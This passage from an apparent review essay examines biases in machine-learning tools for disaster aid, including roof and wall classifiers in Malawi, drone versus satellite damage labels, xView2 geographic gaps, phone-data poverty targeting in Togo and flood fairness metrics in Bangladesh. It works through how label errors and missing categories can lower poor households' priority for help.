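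About 40 of the 1,451 buildings had thatched roofs. The roof model found roughly 49% of them, a figure that is imprecise because there were so few, and 67% of the roofs it labelled as thatch were thatch. Its overall accuracy of 81% barely reflects this problem, since missing every thatched roof would lower accuracy by less than three percentage points. The drone photos covered the whole area and showed thatch as often as it occurs. The model failed because it had few examples and because thatch looks like bare ground from above, although a person can easily tell the two apart.

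The wall model had a more basic flaw, in that it was trained only to tell brick from concrete. Its developers used 1,812 street photos, about half of them from Blantyre, a city in the south. Online workers labelled the wall materials, but mud was not an option. Metal, wood, glass and thatch together made up only about 5% of the photos, so the developers dropped them. A survey of 955 households in one part of Karonga found that about 26% had other or mixed walls, and that concrete was uncommon.

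The system then sorts houses into three classes. A permanent house has an iron roof and brick or concrete walls, a traditional one has a thatched roof and walls of a material such as mud, and a semi-permanent one mixes the two. Brick and concrete both count as permanent materials, so the wall model's output can never change a house's class. The table shows how the system handles four kinds of house.

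| House | True class | Class if the model reads the roof correctly | Class if it takes thatch for iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron roof, brick walls | Permanent | Permanent | |
| Iron roof, mud walls | Semi-permanent | Permanent | |
| Thatched roof, brick walls | Semi-permanent | Semi-permanent | Permanent |
| Thatched roof, mud walls | Traditional | Semi-permanent | Permanent |

A house that goes through both models cannot be classed as traditional, the class that floods damage most easily. Nearly all the errors make a house look safer than it is. The exceptions occur when the model mistakes an iron roof for thatch, which moves a better-housed family up the list.

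The system combines a house's class with one of five levels of social vulnerability, based on factors such as age, health and education, to place the household on a 15-step ranking. Suppose steps 1 to 5 are for permanent houses, 6 to 10 for semi-permanent ones and 11 to 15 for traditional ones. A family with the middle level of social vulnerability in a thatched mud house belongs on step 13. The system puts the family on step 8 if it recognises the thatch and on step 3 if it does not. The designers meant the ranking to guide which houses to strengthen before a flood and whom to help first afterwards, so the error could lower this family's priority for both.

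The project was an experiment, and the audit does not report that anyone lost aid. Masinde and colleagues concluded that agencies should not use the system until somebody fixes these biases. They recommend training the models on added photos of the missing wall types and altered copies of photos of the rare ones. They did not involve Karonga's residents in the audit, which they list as a limitation.

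### Two labels for one building

The Karonga audit could compare the wall model with a household survey, but auditors of damage models usually have only labels made from overhead images. The 29% disagreement between drone and satellite labels cited earlier is the lowest figure that Manzini and colleagues calculated. Many of the buildings appeared in several satellite images, and the 29% figure uses an image whose label matched the drone label whenever there was one. The disagreement rises to 32% when using the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone photo, and to 36% when choosing mismatched labels wherever possible.

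By contrast, labels from two satellite images of the same building disagreed only 7% of the time. Reviewers saw all of a building's satellite images together, which probably made those labels more consistent, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The satellite labels also showed less severe damage. Both sets of labels had similar numbers of destroyed buildings, but the drone set had more than twice as many buildings in the "major damage" class. Drone photos show details of 2 to 5 centimetres, compared with 30 to 80 for satellite images, so the drone labels may well be more accurate. However, neither kind of photo shows water damage inside a house, and the researchers had no inspectors' reports to check the labels against. Hurricane Ian accounted for around 90% of the buildings.

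*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness of hand-made labels. Analysts may mark a building as "possibly damaged" because there is debris nearby or the house next door is damaged, so the label partly describes the neighbourhood.

Labels that overlook damage under intact roofs can mislead an audit. Suppose a hurricane damages 100 of the 200 houses in each of two neighbourhoods. In the first, wind tears off roofs, and labellers looking from above spot 90 of the damaged houses. In the second, water ruins rooms under intact roofs, and they spot 50. A model trained on these labels finds 90% of the labelled damage in each neighbourhood and flags no other houses. An audit using the same labels would rate the model equally good at finding damage in both neighbourhoods, but it finds 81 of the 100 damaged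 houses in the first and 45 in the second.

| | Wind damage | Water damage |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged houses | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled as damaged | 90 | 50 |
| Flagged by the model | 81 | 45 |
| Detection rate according to the labels | 90% | 90% |
| True detection rate | 81% | 45% |

An auditor who trusts the labels will report equal detection rates, much as the hospital's risk score looked fair when checked against medical bills. The auditor may also reject a better model. If a new model finds all 50 houses labelled as damaged in the flooded neighbourhood, plus 30 damaged houses that labellers overlooked, the auditor will count those 30 as false alarms. The measured false positive rate there will rise from zero to 20% (30 of the 150 houses labelled undamaged), although every flag is correct.

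Manzini and colleagues question the value of a 10% improvement in a model's agreement with aerial labels when the labels disagree for 29% of buildings.

### Damage models in unfamiliar places

Even with perfect labels, a model could work better in some places than in others. *Geographic Bias Analysis and Cross-Domain Generalization in Deep Learning-Based Building Damage Assessment* (Kshirsagar, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested the top three entries from a US defence agency's competition, xView2. The competition used xBD, a collection of satellite images from 19 disasters, with North American events heavily represented. The researchers built 17 test sets, each from 10% of the images of one location.

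They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate (r) with the share of flags that are right (p):

F1 = 2pr/(p + r)

A perfect model scores 1. The Karonga roof model would score 0.57 on thatch. The table gives the competition winner's scores for each damage grade in some of the locations.

| Location | Disaster | Minor | Major | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | Wind | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
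| Florida | Wind | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Arkansas | Flood | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Nepal | Flood | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Haiti | Wind | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Mexico | Earthquake | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Guatemala | Volcano | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Sunda Strait | Tsunami | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The winner located buildings well everywhere, with scores from 0.84 to 0.94, but was much worse at grading damage, especially outside the United States.

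Kshirsagar and colleagues' results weaken their argument that terrain and building style matter more than the amount of training data. They base this argument on Nepal, which they call the worst case even though it had the most training images. But Mexico, Guatemala and the Sunda Strait had lower damage scores than Nepal, and Nepal's score for major damage was among the best.

The type of disaster also complicates the comparison. The winner scored even lower on destroyed buildings in the Arkansas flood than in the Nepal flood, so its low score in Nepal may be due to the difficulty of assessing flood damage. Some of the zeros could mean that the test images contained hardly any buildings with that grade of damage. The results are a good reason to check these models locally before relying on them in Guatemala or Mexico, but they do not separate the effect of place from that of the disaster.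 They also do not compare rich and poor households within any location.

In Texas, Haiti and Portugal, the researchers gave a model extra image layers that sharpen edges and contrast, then trained it further on a small number of labelled local images. Its scores rose by 41% for minor damage and 60% for major damage compared with the benchmarks. A method that needs no local labels achieved smaller gains of 24% and 40%. For the larger gains to help rescuers after a real disaster, someone would have to label local images within hours or days.

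Published scores may also be too high. Cioppa and colleagues note that the xBD documentation does not make clear whether the same region can appear in both the training and test images. A model has an easier test on a region it was trained on than on a new disaster. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* avoided this problem by training on six disasters and testing on four others. Its best model had an average F1 score of 0.55 across five classes, compared with 0.18 for a random baseline.

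Accuracy can also depend on the condition of neighbouring buildings. Kshirsagar and colleagues cite earlier research in which the top five xView2 entries did well in devastated areas but poorly on damaged buildings surrounded by undamaged ones. To study the problem, researchers blended single damaged buildings into pictures of undamaged streets. A poor family's flimsy house would be such a building if it collapsed while the sturdier houses around it stayed intact.

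### Phone records and cash in Togo

The strongest study of aid allocation examines a cash programme in Togo during the Covid-19 pandemic. When the virus reached the country in 2020, the government had no register of household incomes. It launched Novissi, which first paid informal workers around the capital through their mobile phones. The government then wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons (small rural districts), but could afford to pay only 29% of those who registered.

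Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the model used to choose the recipients in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They surveyed phone users about their living conditions and trained it to predict poverty from records of calls, texts, mobile data and payments. To evaluate it, they used 8,915 survey responses to calculate what share of the poorest 29% each method would leave out, which they call the exclusion error.

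| Method | Poorest 29% left out |
|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% |
| Random choice | 70% |
| Informal workers first, as in the capital | 78% |

The model was the best of the available methods, yet it missed 53% of the people it was supposed to find, the poorest 29%. Each method selects as many people as there are in that group, so 53% of the people the model selected were outside it. The capital's rule would have done worse in the countryside than selecting people at random.

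The survey's measure of poverty was an estimate, because interviewers could not measure consumption over the phone. The researchers instead predicted consumption from 12 facts about each household, using a formula that explains about 48% of the variation nationwide. The 53% therefore measures the disagreement between two predictions. In a simulated national programme, with consumption measured in person, the model's exclusion error was 50%. Choosing farm workers, the poorest occupational group, gave a slightly lower error of 48%. The 12-fact formula lowered it to 37%, but Togo did not have those facts for the whole population.

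Aiken and colleagues also found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, and found no significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic groups, religions or age groups. They compared the share of each group that a method selected with the share that was poor. This comparison suits aid better than a test for equal selection rates. No method matched the shares exactly, and choosing by location produced the largest gaps.

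But these fairness results cover only the 4,171 households, out of 6,171 in the national survey, whose phone numbers the researchers could match to recent records. Households that gave no number lived on an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. In rural areas, 33% of women and 71% of men owned a phone.

Suppose a rural area has 1,000 poor women and 1,000 poor men, their phone ownership matches these figures, and the model finds 47% of the phone owners of each sex. It would select about 155 women and 334 men. An audit of phone owners would show equal detection rates of 47%, even though the model found 16% of all the poor women and 33% of all the poor men. The real gap was probably smaller, because phone ownership had grown since the survey and several people could register with separate SIM cards on one phone.

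Hurdles to registration also excluded people, and a better model would not have helped those who never registered. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 28% of those who tried failed. The average registration took four attempts.

The model also quickly became less accurate. When it and the phone records were about 18 months out of date, the share of its choices that were correct fell by 10% to 14%, nearly cancelling its advantage over choosing by location. After a flood or earthquake, poverty may also be the wrong thing to predict, because the poorest people are not always the worst hit. Aiken and colleagues suggest training a model to detect whose consumption has fallen most.

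### Equal predictions or equal errors in Bangladesh

In their study of floods in Bangladesh, Yesmin and Akter train their damage predictions to be independent of district. This is poorly suited to allocating aid by need when a flood hits some districts much harder than others. The effect on the final ranking is smaller because 40% of each subdistrict's priority score comes from a separate measure of vulnerability that includes poverty and housing.

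Yesmin and Akter also report the difference in average error between the haor, a flood-prone wetland region, and the other areas. This measure fits the purpose better because errors can be equal even when damage is not. However, the paper gives two conflicting versions of the result. In its table, the gap falls from $1.18 million to $0.67 million, a reduction of 43%. In its text, the average error falls from $3.50 million to $2.89 million in the haor and rises from $2.12 million to $2.89 million elsewhere. That would reduce the gap from $1.38 million to zero, but the text also gives the reduction as 43%.

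If the text is right, much of the equality came from making predictions worse outside the haor. The average error over all the test areas rose from $2.64 million to $2.89 million. Equal average errors can also hide a serious bias, because they don't show whether predictions are too high or too low. A model that puts every haor subdistrict $2.89 million too low and every other one $2.89 million too high would pass this test, but using its predictions to allocate aid would shift money away from the haor.

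The results for single districts are even less certain, because the few test subdistricts are spread over 11 districts and most districts' figures come from only one or two of them. Yesmin and Akter report that one badly flooded subdistrict moved from 14th to 6th in the ranking. That may have been an improvement, but the study is a simulation, and no agency used the ranking to distribute aid.

### From errors to lost aid

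Few audits cover tools that agencies have used in a real emergency. The Togo study is the main exception, but it only compares whom each method would select and does not measure what happened to the poor people left out. The best-documented harm from aerial damage labels is the demolition of repairable houses in Lake Charles, which resulted from human mistakes.

The drone system described in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* was used after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in Florida. It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and staff inspected all the results before passing them to emergency managers. Its developers have not yet measured its effect on the response. They also did not study whether managers' choices of where to fly the drones reflected existing inequalities, which matters because the system cannot assess a house that no drone photographs.

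User demand for audits seems weak. The developers trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies and were surprised by how little the trainees asked about accuracy. Only one question was about the model's evaluation. Most practitioners wanted to know whether the output would fit their existing software and procedures.

An agency could find out who loses aid by sending inspectors to a random sample of homes, including those the software marked as undamaged, and recording what help each household later received. To distinguish a group where the software detects 80% of damaged homes from one where it detects 60%, the agency would need about 80 damaged homes from each group. If the disaster damaged a quarter of the homes in each group, inspectors would have to visit roughly 320 homes per group.
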